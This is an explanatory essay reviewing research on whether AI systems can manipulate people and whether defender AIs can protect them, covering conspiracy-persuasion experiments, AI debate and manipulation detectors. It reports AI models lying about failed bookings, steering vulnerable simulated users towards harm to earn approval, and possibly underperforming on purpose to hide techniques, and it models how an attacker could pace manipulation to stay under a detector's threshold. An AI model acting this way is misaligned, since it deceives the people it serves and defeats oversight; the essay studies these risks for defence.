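Nobody in the trial lost money or damaged a friendship, and people may be more careful with their own savings. The products had no brand names, so participants had little to go on except short descriptions and the AI's advice. The trial also measured choices, and being persuaded to pick the wrong fitness tracker is very different from adopting an ideology. Even so, the trial supports the exception in the evolutionary argument, that people who resist strangers well can be easy to mislead once they have accepted someone as an adviser.

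For a defender, checking whether advisers deserve the principal's trust may therefore matter more than covering 100 weaknesses one at a time. Most people rely on only a few advisers, so there are fewer things to check. But a failure would be serious, and in Wei Dai's scenario of the friendly acquaintance, the attacker spends months earning this kind of trust.

### Human judgement under heavier optimisation

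Wei Dai accepts that people have defences that work against other people much of the time. He worries that these would fail against a far more powerful optimiser, and he bases this on a comparison with machine learning. An image classifier may label ordinary photographs almost perfectly and still mislabel a panda as a gibbon after someone has altered the pixels too slightly for a human to notice. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. Classifiers also tend to fail on pictures that differ from those they were trained on.

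Wei Dai used to think of human errors as something like software bugs, which appear in rare and unusual cases. That comparison led him to his current view that people probably behave sensibly only in a small region of possible situations, whose edges nobody knows how to define, and badly outside it. If so, even a very long list of weaknesses would understate the problem, because an attacker could lead someone out of the region in almost any direction. A defender would have to keep the person it protects within the region, and would risk keeping out new ideas as well.

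He gives some examples of people already outside it. He suggests that many ineffective charities succeed because they trigger the feeling of helping others without helping much, and that Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults may be cases where people found such inputs for other people.

Another AI safety researcher objected that the analogy is weaker than it looks. People can reason explicitly and notice when a problem is beyond them, and their reasoning has worked in environments very unlike the one they evolved in, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to those they were trained on. Wei Dai replied that quick intuition and slow reasoning do check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree. But both can be wrong in the same direction, as when someone reasons their way to what they already wanted to believe, and sometimes a person is so confident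 in one that it overrides the other. Slow reasoning would also offer little protection against the wrong but irresistible arguments he worries about.

Christiano takes a position between the two. He agrees that people behave badly on some inputs and that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating values. But he thinks the details of the problem and the available remedies are quite different from those for machine-learning systems.

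The single-flaw argument depends heavily on how an attacker would find the right input. People who attack an image classifier can usually test thousands of altered pictures on it, or use its internal workings to calculate which pixels to change. An attacker cannot reset a person after a failed sentence and try another, so they would have to practise on other people or on a simulation and hope that what worked there also worked on the target. Adversarial examples made for one image classifier often fool others with a different design, but it is unclear whether flaws found in a simulated person would carry over to the real one.

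Experiments so far, such as the single round of training in the levers study, have involved very little optimisation of this kind and have brought only modest gains. That is some evidence that humans have no weaknesses that are both enormous and easy to find. But we can infer little from it about the kind of system in Wei Dai's argument, which could search through millions of possible conversations with an accurate model of one particular person.

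### Differences between people

People also differ in what works on them, which gives an attacker a choice of targets as well as methods. Suppose 2% of people are vulnerable to some approach. In an organisation of 50 employees chosen at random, the chance that at least one is vulnerable is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. That is a serious problem if any employee can hand over the keys to the building, but much less serious if the attacker needs to manipulate a majority of the employees.

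An AI can learn to pick out vulnerable people without anyone telling it to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B, to get a thumbs up from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist to people who were tempted by drugs, theft or violence. Most of the users gave good ratings to sensible advice, but the researchers made a minority "gameable", meaning that these users rewarded the model for encouraging them to give in.

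When only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users to act on their temptations while still giving the rest appropriate advice, because this earned the most approval overall. The researchers showed the trained model two messages that differed only in how they described the user's character, and it gave harmful advice to one user and good advice to the other. They saw little sign that the effect would disappear if the vulnerable group were even smaller.

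Blocking one kind of manipulation sometimes led the model to learn another. In a different setting, where its ticket-booking tool didn't work, the model learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then used a second AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model stopped lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of making one, for instance by mentioning bad weather at their destination. This is a small example of the single-flaw argument, because the model still learned a less obvious way to get good ratings after the filter blocked the obvious one.

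Targeting also makes the harm hard to see in averages. With 2% of users gameable, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Persuasion experiments that report only an average can miss such harm too. An average shift of 2 points on a 100-point scale could mean that everyone moved 2 points or, much more worryingly, that 2% of people moved the full 100 and everyone else didn't move.

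The study's main weakness is that the users weren't real. The researchers wrote the vulnerable users' gullibility or dependence into their background descriptions, which gave the model plenty of clues, although the results held up when the descriptions were less explicit. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much further.

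Later work with simulated users suggests that longer conversations help a manipulator who adapts to the person. Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025), in *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, told AI assistants to steer users towards bad decisions. One assistant, trying to stop a user from reporting misconduct at work, praised the integrity of the user's father and then warned that the user might lose their job. Simulated users accepted the bad advice in 15% of conversations with no extra exchange and 36% of those with one. This was a short hackathon project, and language models playing people may give in more easily than people do.

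Among real people, vulnerable individuals may be harder to spot. Sabour and colleagues looked for traits that predicted who would follow the manipulative agents. People with lower self-esteem made somewhat worse financial decisions. People who were unemployed or trusted AI more also seemed to do worse, but the evidence for this was weaker. All these links were weak, and the researchers tested enough traits that some links would probably have appeared by chance. An early version of their paper also listed openness to experience as a risk in both kinds of decision, but it doesn't appear in the results section of a later version.

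An attacker with months of conversation can learn a person's weak spots from what they respond to, without a questionnaire. An equally capable defender that reads the same conversations can learn as much about the person it protects. The attacker's remaining advantage is that it can often choose whom to attack. If everyone relies on the same defender, a gap in it exposes all of them at once. If they rely on different defenders, the attacker can look for the people whose defenders are weakest.

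## Whether truths and complex values are harder or easier to spread

Being able to tell the truth may give a defender an advantage that doesn't depend on covering anyone's weaknesses. How much this helps depends on what persuades people.

Sounding calm and expert is a symmetric technique, because it gives a speaker credibility whether or not they are right. Offering the listener a way to check a claim is asymmetric, because it works better when the claim is true. If someone says a shop closes at six and suggests calling to confirm, a call will expose the error if the shop closes at five. The difference is one of degree, because a liar can make the same offer to a listener who is unlikely to call.

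Suppose that an hour of talking, with every technique available, shifts a belief by 10 points if the claim is true, and that 2 of those points come from asymmetric techniques, which work only for true claims. A liar can still get the other 8, and can make up the difference by talking for 15 more minutes. The defender may do much worse than this suggests, because many symmetric techniques bypass a person's judgement. A defender that refuses to use any symmetric techniques gets only 2 points an hour, compared with the liar's 8. Such a defender beats the liar only if asymmetric techniques supply more than half of the total effect.

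### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans to compare how well AI promotes and debunks conspiracy theories. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. A language model then argued for or against the theory by text, usually for five to ten minutes, and the participant rated it again. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false, so a model arguing against a theory was nearly always arguing for the truth.

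The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, which the researchers allowed to invent evidence. Participants' belief started at 55 on average. The model raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the data fit anything from a 4-point advantage for the conspiracy to a 1-point advantage for the truth. In the second experiment, the standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. Its safeguards hardly mattered, because it tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers told it to.

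On this evidence, what makes AI persuasive in a short conversation mostly helps attackers and defenders equally. A defender can't expect to win on average just because it is right, although the attacker doesn't seem to gain much from being wrong either.

Participants also liked the misleading AI better, rated its arguments as stronger, and said it told them more they hadn't heard before. Their trust in AI rose slightly more too. Costello and colleagues suggest that this was partly because people had chosen theories they found somewhat plausible, so the sceptical AI had to challenge their judgement. An AI that defended people from manipulation in real life would have the same problem every day, and they could switch it off.

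The averages don't show that large changes in belief were more often towards the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Misleading arguments tended to persuade many people that the theory might be true, while accurate ones led a smaller number to give it up almost entirely. This matters if an attacker needs committed converts rather than a little more doubt across a large population. The researchers looked for the pattern only after seeing the data, but it appeared again in the fourth experiment. Part of it may come from the scale, since someone who starts at 55 has more room to fall than to rise.

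### Undoing the damage

The researchers had to correct everyone they had misled, so the study also tested defence. They first told participants that the AI might have used made-up information. A new copy of GPT-4o then went through the false claims and rebutted them. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below its starting level.

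In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case against their theory also received a correction, which left the effect of that conversation intact. Checking a conversation for false claims is therefore a good example of an asymmetric technique. On average, it undid all of a dishonest persuader's effect but very little of a mostly honest persuader's effect.

But the correcting AI had an easy job. It could read the whole conversation and the persuader's secret instructions, the researchers had already vouched for it, and it spoke to people minutes after the persuader had finished and could no longer reach them. Christiano's AI would have the transcript but none of the other advantages. The researchers also measured belief only right after the correction, so the results don't show whether people later came to believe the original claims again.

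People who were misled and then corrected also ended up more sympathetic to their theory than people who heard only the case against it, by about 6 points in the first experiment and 10 in the second. Some of the deception's effect may have lasted, or the correction may have been weaker because it was meant to rebut particular claims rather than the whole theory.

The overshoot past the starting point is harmless for theories that are nearly all false. It would be a problem for a defender meant to leave people with the values they would have had without the attack, because pushing them 5 points past those values would also influence them.

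### Telling the persuader to be truthful

In the third experiment, the researchers told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The model raised belief in the conspiracy theories by only 4.6 points when it argued for them, but still lowered belief by 11.0 points when it argued against them. The share of false claims in conversations promoting a theory fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

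The instruction reduced the model's effect in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't, and it often argued the other side once it began to list accurate facts. Those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. When the model did promote the theory, its effect was about 64% of what it was without the instruction. By these figures, weaker arguments explain a little more than half of the overall reduction, and the model's failures to promote the theory explain the rest. The researchers did not preregister this experiment and recruited the comparison samples separately, but the reduction is too large for either point to matter much.

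A rule of truthfulness therefore hinders a dishonest attacker a lot but barely affects a defender. But somebody has to impose the rule on the attacker's AI. A developer can do that when people use its model through a website, but an attacker who runs a model on their own computers will leave out the instruction to be truthful.

The remaining 4.6 points are also a warning that an AI can mislead by choosing which true things to mention, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. Even without the instruction, most of what the model said in favour of the conspiracies was accurate. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the model still raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. Someone checking those conversations for false claims would find little to correct.

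### Newer models, and what people would post

The fourth experiment repeated the test on 1,272 people with four of the most advanced models at the time. The researchers again allowed the models to invent evidence but left the developers' safeguards in place. Three of the models usually followed their instructions.

| Model | Change in belief when told to argue for the theory (points) | Change when told to argue against it (points) | False claims when told to argue for it |
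|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

All three models moved people further than GPT-4o had, in both directions, and wrote about twice as much. Claude's claims were false about half as often as the others', and it promoted the theories at least as well. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but this fits the levers study's finding that allowing an AI to make things up doesn't make it more persuasive.

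When the researchers told the fourth model, GPT-5.2, to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of cases and refused in another 15.6%, and belief fell by 14.0 points. So a developer can build a capable model that promotes truths more readily than falsehoods. This protects people only if attackers can't get an equally good model without that feature, and here they could have used any of the other three.

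In the fourth experiment, people also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. The truth had a large advantage on this measure. After the AI argued against a theory, the share of people who would have posted in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would have posted against it rose by 22.2. When the AI argued for a theory, Claude and Grok each raised the share who would have posted in support by less than 9 points, increases that could be due to chance, and Gemini had no detectable effect. Even counting only conversations in which the models followed their instructions, arguing against a theory had about three times as large an effect on what people would post as arguing for it.

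Costello and colleagues think people are more careful about what they say in public, where being wrong can damage their reputation. That caution would hinder an attacker who needs converts to recruit their friends, as in Wei Dai's scenario. If each convert brings in 0.9 others on average, a single conversion eventually produces 10 converts in total. At half that rate, it produces fewer than 2. But nobody in the experiment published anything, and the petition study showed that opinions can be poor predictors of actions. An AI that has the resources to talk to everyone directly also has less need for converts to spread its message.

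In the same study, political views and age did not reliably affect how easily people were persuaded. People who trusted AI more were persuaded more in both directions, so teaching the public to distrust AI would weaken defenders as well as attackers.

### Debates before a less informed judge

Participants in these conversations heard one side at a time. AI safety researchers have also studied debate, in which two AIs argue for different answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. The researchers hope that a lie is harder to defend than the truth when an equally capable opponent can point out its flaws.

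Early results were encouraging. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had AIs debate questions about a story that the judge could not read. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. In the levers study, by contrast, an AI trained to persuade people with nobody opposing it became less accurate.

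The quotation checker probably contributed to this result, because it gave the honest side a technique that the dishonest side could not use as well. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also tested debate on mathematics, programming and logic, with language models as judges. On every kind of task, judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser arguing for a randomly assigned answer. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped when the debaters had a text the judge lacked, but the results were mixed on other tasks.

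In later work on more contested beliefs, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Those who watched two AIs debate were about 10% more accurate overall than those who consulted one AI. The benefit was much smaller for people who began with sceptical views about COVID-19 than for people with mainstream ones, even though the sceptics had more to correct.

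In theory, a dishonest AI debater can hide a mistake in a long argument so well that an equally capable opponent can't find it, because finding the mistake may take far more computing power than hiding it did. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents debate rules under which an honest debater can win with roughly the same computing power as its opponent. The proof assumes that small errors in judging individual steps don't affect the conclusion too much. Many real arguments may not meet that condition, but the result shows that exposing a mistake doesn't always take more computing power than hiding it.

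I think debate is the best evidence that truth can have an advantage between equally capable AIs. But it needs a judge who knows there are two sides and waits to hear both. Christiano chats with his acquaintance without thinking of himself as a judge, and he would find it exhausting if every friendly message were followed by a counterargument. Debate also needs a question with a right answer, and questions about how to live may not have one.

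### Values that nobody can fact-check

The truth can still protect people's values indirectly, because many ideologies depend on factual claims. A movement that blames an ethnic group for secretly controlling the banks is less attractive to someone who learns that the group doesn't control them. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues report that short conversations with an AI reduced belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories, in an experiment with 1,224 American adults who endorsed one. These theories are centuries old and closely tied to people's religious and political identities, so they should be among the hardest beliefs to change.

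An attacker can avoid fact-checking by choosing an ideology that makes few factual claims. For example, "Loyalty to the group matters more than anything else" contains no factual claim to check. A defender could point out what happened to people who lived by that rule, but someone who really holds the value can accept all of that history without giving up the value.

Christiano's worry that some values are catchier than others applies most clearly here. A simple ideology seems likely to spread more easily than most people's actual values, because those values involve many considerations that people weigh differently from case to case.

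One reason to expect simple creeds to be easier to spread than complex values is that it's easier to check whether someone has adopted them. An attacker can just ask whether the person accepts the creed's central principle. It is much harder to check whether someone has learned to balance honesty against kindness the way a particular thoughtful person does, so an AI trained to spread that balance would get a noisier training signal.

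Simple ideas also survive retelling better. Suppose each part of an idea has a 95% chance of surviving each retelling intact. An idea with one part then survives five retellings with probability 0.95^5, or about 77%, while an idea with ten parts survives them intact with probability 0.95^50, or about 8%. AI may weaken this effect, because an AI tutor could explain the ten-part idea to each person directly, with no retelling. If complex values have spread less mostly because good teachers are scarce, AI could help them more than it helps slogans.

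Wei Dai thinks that people with complex, uncertain values are at a disadvantage even when their AIs are as capable as anyone else's. They might want their AI to argue for their current views, but only in ways that would not mislead others, and only until they find a better view. That is hard to put into an instruction, and an AI that follows it will pass up many opportunities for persuasion that a fanatic's AI would take.

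Complex values also offer some protection, which makes me less pessimistic than Wei Dai about this. If an attacker talks someone out of one of the ten things they care about, the other nine may still give them reasons to resist the next step. But if someone judges everything by a single principle, a persuader can redirect everything they do by reinterpreting that principle. Complexity helps only if the person's values are partly independent, and it does little against an attacker who can work through them one at a time.

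Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about advanced AI, argues that even if humanity solves the technical problem of alignment, values such as beauty or the prevention of suffering might lose out in the long run to "locust-like" values that favour growth and power for their own sake. Protecting people from manipulation would not prevent this, because a group that spends all its resources on growth does not need to change anyone's mind to overtake one that spends some on beauty.

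### Which ideas spread in practice

How far an AI can shift people's beliefs depends on the claim. In the conspiracy experiments, the gap between the effects of arguing for and against a theory was 38.7 points for the claim that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job, but 18.3 for claims of a cover-up at Area 51, an American military base featured in stories about aliens. Each figure combines shifts towards and away from belief, so it measures how easily a belief changes, not how easily an AI can instil it.

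Studies of social media measure spreading more directly. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) found that false stories on Twitter were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, and suggested that this was because they were more novel. This finding and the reluctance to post conspiracy theories that Costello and colleagues found can both be true, because a story can spread widely if a few people are keen to share it, while the experiment asked everyone, including people who rarely post. The findings about novelty are consistent, since participants in the experiment said the AI promoting conspiracies told them more that was new to them.

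The closest evidence on values is *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (Brady, Wills and colleagues, 2017), which found that each additional word that was both moral and emotional, such as "hate" or "shame", went with about 20% more retweets for tweets about divisive political issues. The effect was weaker between liberals and conservatives than within each group, so such language seems better at rousing people who already agree than at converting people who don't. The finding suggests that slogans have an advantage over careful moral reasoning, but this may help less in Wei Dai's scenario, where the attacker needs to convert someone.

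None of these studies compares a simple set of values with a complex one while holding the persuader's skill constant. A researcher could have the same AI teach one group a single moral rule and another group a way of balancing several, then test both groups on new cases months later. Without such results, the claim that simple values spread more easily is a plausible guess supported by indirect evidence. I give it much less weight than the finding that AI can argue for falsehoods about as well as for truths.

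The simplicity of an idea may also matter less than who holds it. Wei Dai argues that morality is in large part a status game, in which people adopt values that raise their standing with others. If he is right, an attacker could spread even a complicated ideology by making it look fashionable among people its targets admire, for instance with thousands of fake accounts. The truth would help a defender here, because it could show that the accounts are fake. The defender could do much less if the attacker had persuaded the admired people themselves.

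## Whether recognising manipulation is as hard as producing it

A defender can rebut false claims and expose fake accounts, but it has a harder job when a friendly acquaintance argues for an ideology, because it must judge whether the conversation itself is manipulative. Christiano argued in 2021 that this judgement takes about as much skill as manipulating someone, so a defender as capable as the manipulator should manage it. Wei Dai disagreed, using the friendly acquaintance as a hypothetical example.

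### The argument from equal foresight

Christiano wrote a story about a future in which AI goes badly wrong but AIs still protect most people from AI persuasion. Wei Dai asked how anyone could avoid manipulative messages without retreating into a bubble of trusted people and AIs. Christiano answered that he would ignore messages from strangers, and that automated systems would read most other messages first and tell him what effect the sender intended.

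Christiano expected defensive AI systems to work because a manipulator has to predict how its target will react. Say an AI drafts twenty emails asking Christiano for a loan and sends the one most likely to succeed, which it gives a 40% chance. A defender that predicts him equally well will also put the chance at 40%. If he normally agrees to 5% of such requests, and this email gives no good reason for an exception, the defender should warn him. It can also point out any false claims in the email or, if the email contains a threat, help him stick to his policy on threats. Christiano thought the problem might still be too hard for civilisation to cope with, but he didn't think it was especially hard in principle.

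Wei Dai replied that the friendly acquaintance's AI wouldn't need obvious lies or threats. Any mistake in its argument for the ideology would be a philosophical one. Neither Christiano nor his AI could be sure of spotting it, because nobody knows which kinds of philosophical reasoning reliably lead to the truth.

Wei Dai tried to design a filter in which Christiano's AI would model what an uncompromised Wei Dai would say and flag any message that didn't fit. But people also change their minds without being manipulated. If Wei Dai came to a surprising new view, his own AI might warn him that mentioning it to Christiano would raise his risk of being blocked. People would learn to keep such views to themselves, and moral progress would depend on which views the filters let through. If the filters started out bad, people might never improve them together, because any suggested improvement could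 be part of an attack.

Christiano preferred to judge a message's likely effects rather than whether its sender was compromised. He imagined an attacker whose AI generates several things a person might naturally say next and sends the one that moves the target furthest towards an ideology. An honest friend could have sent any of these messages. An equally capable defender can see that a message favours the ideology, but it can't tell at first whether the sender chose it for that reason. After a few more messages, it should notice that they favour the ideology surprisingly often.

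Christiano then conceded that the defender is at a disadvantage because it never sees the messages that the attacker rejected. It may therefore be unable to tell whether the conversation favours the ideology more than an honest one would, or whether the ideology simply has good arguments behind it. He thought this could happen only if the right conclusion depended on something that other people knew and he and his AI didn't, or if he wanted his AI to defer to a discussion that included other people.

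That exception is broad, because people discuss values in large part to learn what others know. Christiano's other answer was that people could postpone discussing hard moral questions until the most dangerous period of AI development was over, and tell their AIs not to treat untrusted conversations as evidence about what is good. He worried that people would keep arguing on the internet anyway and tell their AIs not to interfere.

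### How many messages it takes to notice

A simple model shows how much the handicap matters. Suppose each message an honest friend might send moves Christiano towards or away from the ideology by a random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At each turn, the attacker thinks of two such messages and sends the one that moves him further towards the ideology. On average, the message sent moves him 1/√π, or about 0.56, towards it.

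After n messages, the attacker has moved Christiano by about 0.56n. An honest friend's total would average 0, with a standard deviation of √n. The attacker's total is therefore about 0.56√n standard deviations above the honest average, which passes 3 after 29 messages. An honest friend would reach a total that high in only about one conversation in 700, so the defender can be fairly confident by then that Christiano is being manipulated. But the attacker has already moved him by about 16 units, while 29 honest messages would typically move him about 5 in either direction.

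This calculation assumes that the defender knows honest messages would average 0. But if the ideology has good arguments, honest friends would also move Christiano towards it. Suppose the defender's best guess for the honest average is 0, with an uncertainty of 0.5. The average effect of n honest messages would then typically differ from 0 by √(0.25 + 1/n). Adding messages shrinks only the 1/n term, so the signal stays below 0.56/0.5, or about 1.1.

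| Messages | Expected total shift | Signal if the defender knows the honest average | Signal if it is unsure by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.6 | 1.8 | 0.95 |
| 29 | 16 | 3.0 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 56 | 5.6 | 1.11 |
| 1,000 | 564 | 17.8 | 1.13 |

The attacker can therefore keep moving Christiano indefinitely without giving the defender strong evidence, but only if it moves him slowly. If it sends the best of ten messages each time, the average shift rises to 1.54 and the signal passes 3 after 77 messages, even with the same uncertainty. An uncertain defender can still stop an attacker that moves him too fast, and this limits the speed of any attacker trying to avoid detection.

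The defender could also measure how much the messages' effects vary. Always sending the better of two messages reduces the standard deviation from 1 to about 0.83. A defender that knew the natural variation could notice this after about 180 messages, without knowing the honest average. But the attacker could hide it by sending the best of four messages half the time and the first one it generates the other half. That would restore the natural variation and still move Christiano by 0.51 per message.

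The defender would do much better if it knew more about honest conversation. With an uncertainty of 0.1 instead of 0.5, it would need about 40 messages to catch the attacker who picks the better of two. It could learn the honest average by studying how other people discuss the same ideology, as long as few of them are attackers. It could also write its own versions of what an honest friend might say, but it would miss arguments that only a real friend would know.

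### Whether models can predict what a conversation will do

Christiano's argument depends on defenders that can predict how messages will affect people. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) found that current models can do this to some extent. They studied 1,035 people in the United States and Britain, each of whom asked GPT-4o for advice on an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim, such as convincing people that investing more is generally beneficial even when the investments are risky. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

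The researchers then gave four models the conversations and the starting ratings, and asked them to predict the final ratings. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. GPT-4o, which had also done the persuading, did best. Its predictions accounted for about a fifth of the variation between people and were wrong by 14 points on average. Telling the models about people's personalities and backgrounds made little difference.

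This gives Christiano's premise modest support. The models had an easier task than a real defender, who has to decide whether to let a message through before anyone has responded to it. The models read the whole conversation, including the person's replies, before making a prediction. The experiment also didn't measure how well an attacker can predict the effects of its own messages, since GPT-4o didn't choose its messages by making such predictions.

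For three of the four models, predictions were about as accurate when the AI had a hidden aim as when it didn't. A defender with this ability could tell that someone was changing their mind, but would still need a way to determine whether manipulation was the cause.

Shen and colleagues also scored the conversations with several existing methods for detecting manipulation and deception. Only one score, a general rating of persuasiveness, was reliably related to how much people's beliefs changed, with a correlation of 0.14. The other correlations were between −0.05 and 0.04. These methods may still be good at finding the tactics they look for. But guilt and flattery may leave someone unmoved when a calm conversation would change their mind, so a filter that blocks the most manipulative-sounding messages could miss the ones that change people's beliefs.

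### Training detectors against persuaders

Detectors might improve by practising against strong attackers, and *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation* (Davidson, 2023) proposes a way to do this. Developers would train a persuader AI, in a secure environment, to convince people of statements the developers already know to be true or false. The persuader would earn a reward whenever someone believed it, so it would learn to manipulate people if that worked. An analyser AI would then study the conversations and describe, in terms people can understand, the techniques the persuader used more often when arguing for something false. A detector AI would learn to spot those techniques.

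The developers would then train the persuader again, this time on people who have the detector's help. This would push it to find new techniques, which the analyser would describe and the detector would learn. They would repeat the process until the persuader stopped finding new ones. The public would get the detector but not the persuader. If another AI later found a way to manipulate people, the detector would probably have been trained on it already.

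The detector might show that an AI is three times as likely to use a certain kind of argument when it is lying as when it is telling the truth. If the AI used that kind of argument for a claim someone thought had a 50% chance of being true, they should lower their estimate to 25%. People could check a random sample of the detector's warnings, because they would understand the techniques it detects.

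An AI that can't use one technique may switch to another, as Williams and colleagues' ticket-booking model did. Repeating Davidson's process could catch the new technique.

Davidson also argued that the contest would settle in favour of the truth. If the persuader sometimes uses asymmetric techniques, which work much better for truths than for falsehoods, the detector would learn to treat them as signs of honesty. The persuader would then do best to use them whenever it argues for something true, and to avoid symmetric techniques, which the detector would treat as warning signs. When it argues for something false, it would have to make up arguments that only look asymmetric.

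Whether the persuader or the detector wins depends on whether the persuader gets better at faking good arguments than the detector gets at spotting fakes. Davidson compares his process to a generative adversarial network, a method for producing realistic images in which one network makes fakes and another tries to detect them. In theory, that training ends when the detector can do no better than guess. But a lying persuader may not be able to imitate an honest one that well, since it can't offer a proof that holds up when checked. The detector's advantage should therefore be greatest on questions where people can check the answer.

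Davidson's argument also assumes that the persuader cares only about winning the current conversation. If it cared about later conversations too, it might avoid asymmetric techniques even when telling the truth, to keep the detector from learning to recognise them. A misaligned persuader might also perform badly on purpose to keep its best techniques secret.

In a comment under Davidson's proposal, Wei Dai asked whether it would work for philosophy, where developers have no list of statements they know to be true or false. Some ways of misleading people might be specific to philosophy and never appear in training on other subjects. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, hoped that detectors could learn what misleading arguments look like on questions with known answers, then recognise them on questions without known answers. He pointed out that humans may have developed the ability to do philosophy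 similarly, since evolution selected them for success at practical tasks. Wei Dai thought this could help, but he also thought philosophical reasoning might partly differ from reasoning about facts.

Their disagreement matters a lot in the friendly acquaintance scenario, because the attacker is promoting values. Researchers could partly test whether Finnveden is right by training a detector on science and history, then trying it on deliberately misleading moral arguments. But they would still have to agree on which moral arguments were misleading.

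Roger Dearnaley raised a different objection in the comments. If the research found techniques that worked reliably on most people, criminals, autocrats and advertisers could use them too. It might be impossible to teach people to resist a technique without revealing it, which would endanger anyone still unprotected. He compared the proposal to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them, and suggested that destroying the results might be safest. David Johnston, who liked the proposal, made the same comparison and asked whether anyone would develop these techniques without the research. Davidson had already listed leaks as a risk.

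How serious this risk is depends on what the research finds. Collecting feedback on persuasion is cheap, so attackers can probably discover easy techniques themselves, and keeping those techniques secret would mainly hurt defenders. The objection is much stronger for powerful techniques that only a large and expensive search would uncover. Releasing the detector could also help attackers, who could revise a message until it no longer triggered a warning. Developers could limit this by running the detector on their own servers and watching for people who submit hundreds of versions of one message.

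Davidson didn't expect his approach to work against every kind of manipulation or every AI. An AI could turn people against a group by never mentioning anything good about it. No single message would reveal this, so someone would have to compare many of its answers about different groups. He guessed that the approach might let people supervise AIs trained with 100 times more effective computing power than they otherwise could, but doubted that it would be enough for an AI with an IQ of 400.

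### How well detectors and people do now

Current detectors are much less sophisticated than the ones Davidson had in mind. Most are general-purpose language models that researchers have asked to label conversations. In the main test in *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) had 150 Americans use GPT-4o to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation. Ten of the model's 28 messages followed instructions to use a "dark pattern", a design or conversational trick that steers people against their interests. In one, it warmly recommended a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than the alternative. In another, it claimed to have a personal memory, such as the smell of bread.

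The researchers chose their detector by testing nine models on 90 messages. The best, Llama 3.3 70B, agreed with the script 92% of the time, while the worst agreed only 40% of the time because it flagged almost every message. In the experiment, agreement fell to about 80%. Some drop was likely, because picking the best of nine models on a small test tends to favour one that scored well partly by chance. For each participant, the detector missed an average of 1.3 of the ten scripted tricks and raised 4.4 false alarms on the other 18 messages.

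These false alarms would be a much bigger problem in everyday life, where manipulation is presumably rarer. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 messages are manipulative. At the same error rates, the detector would catch about 9 of them but also flag about 240 honest messages, so fewer than 4% of its warnings would be right and people would soon learn to ignore them. For half its warnings to be right, while catching just as much manipulation, it would have to flag fewer than 1% of honest messages. In this experiment it flagged about 25%.

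Participants could flag suspicious messages by clicking an icon, but 80% flagged none of the ten tricks. Even the two groups that had read a briefing about dark patterns beforehand flagged only about 10% of the tricks on average. These rates may understate how much people noticed, because someone busy planning a trip may see the flattery and not bother to click. They also don't show whether warnings changed people's choices.

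People do much better when finding manipulation is their main task. Two of the researchers read a sample of 150 messages without knowing which contained scripted tricks. Each recognised a dark pattern in 45 of the 51 messages that were supposed to have one, and wrongly flagged only 2 of the other 99. They had clear definitions of five kinds of trick, some quite blatant.

People who aren't looking for manipulation may barely notice it. In Sabour and colleagues' tests of emotional decisions, 8% to 10% of people given a manipulative agent mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 2.5% of those given the honest one, a difference that could be due to chance.

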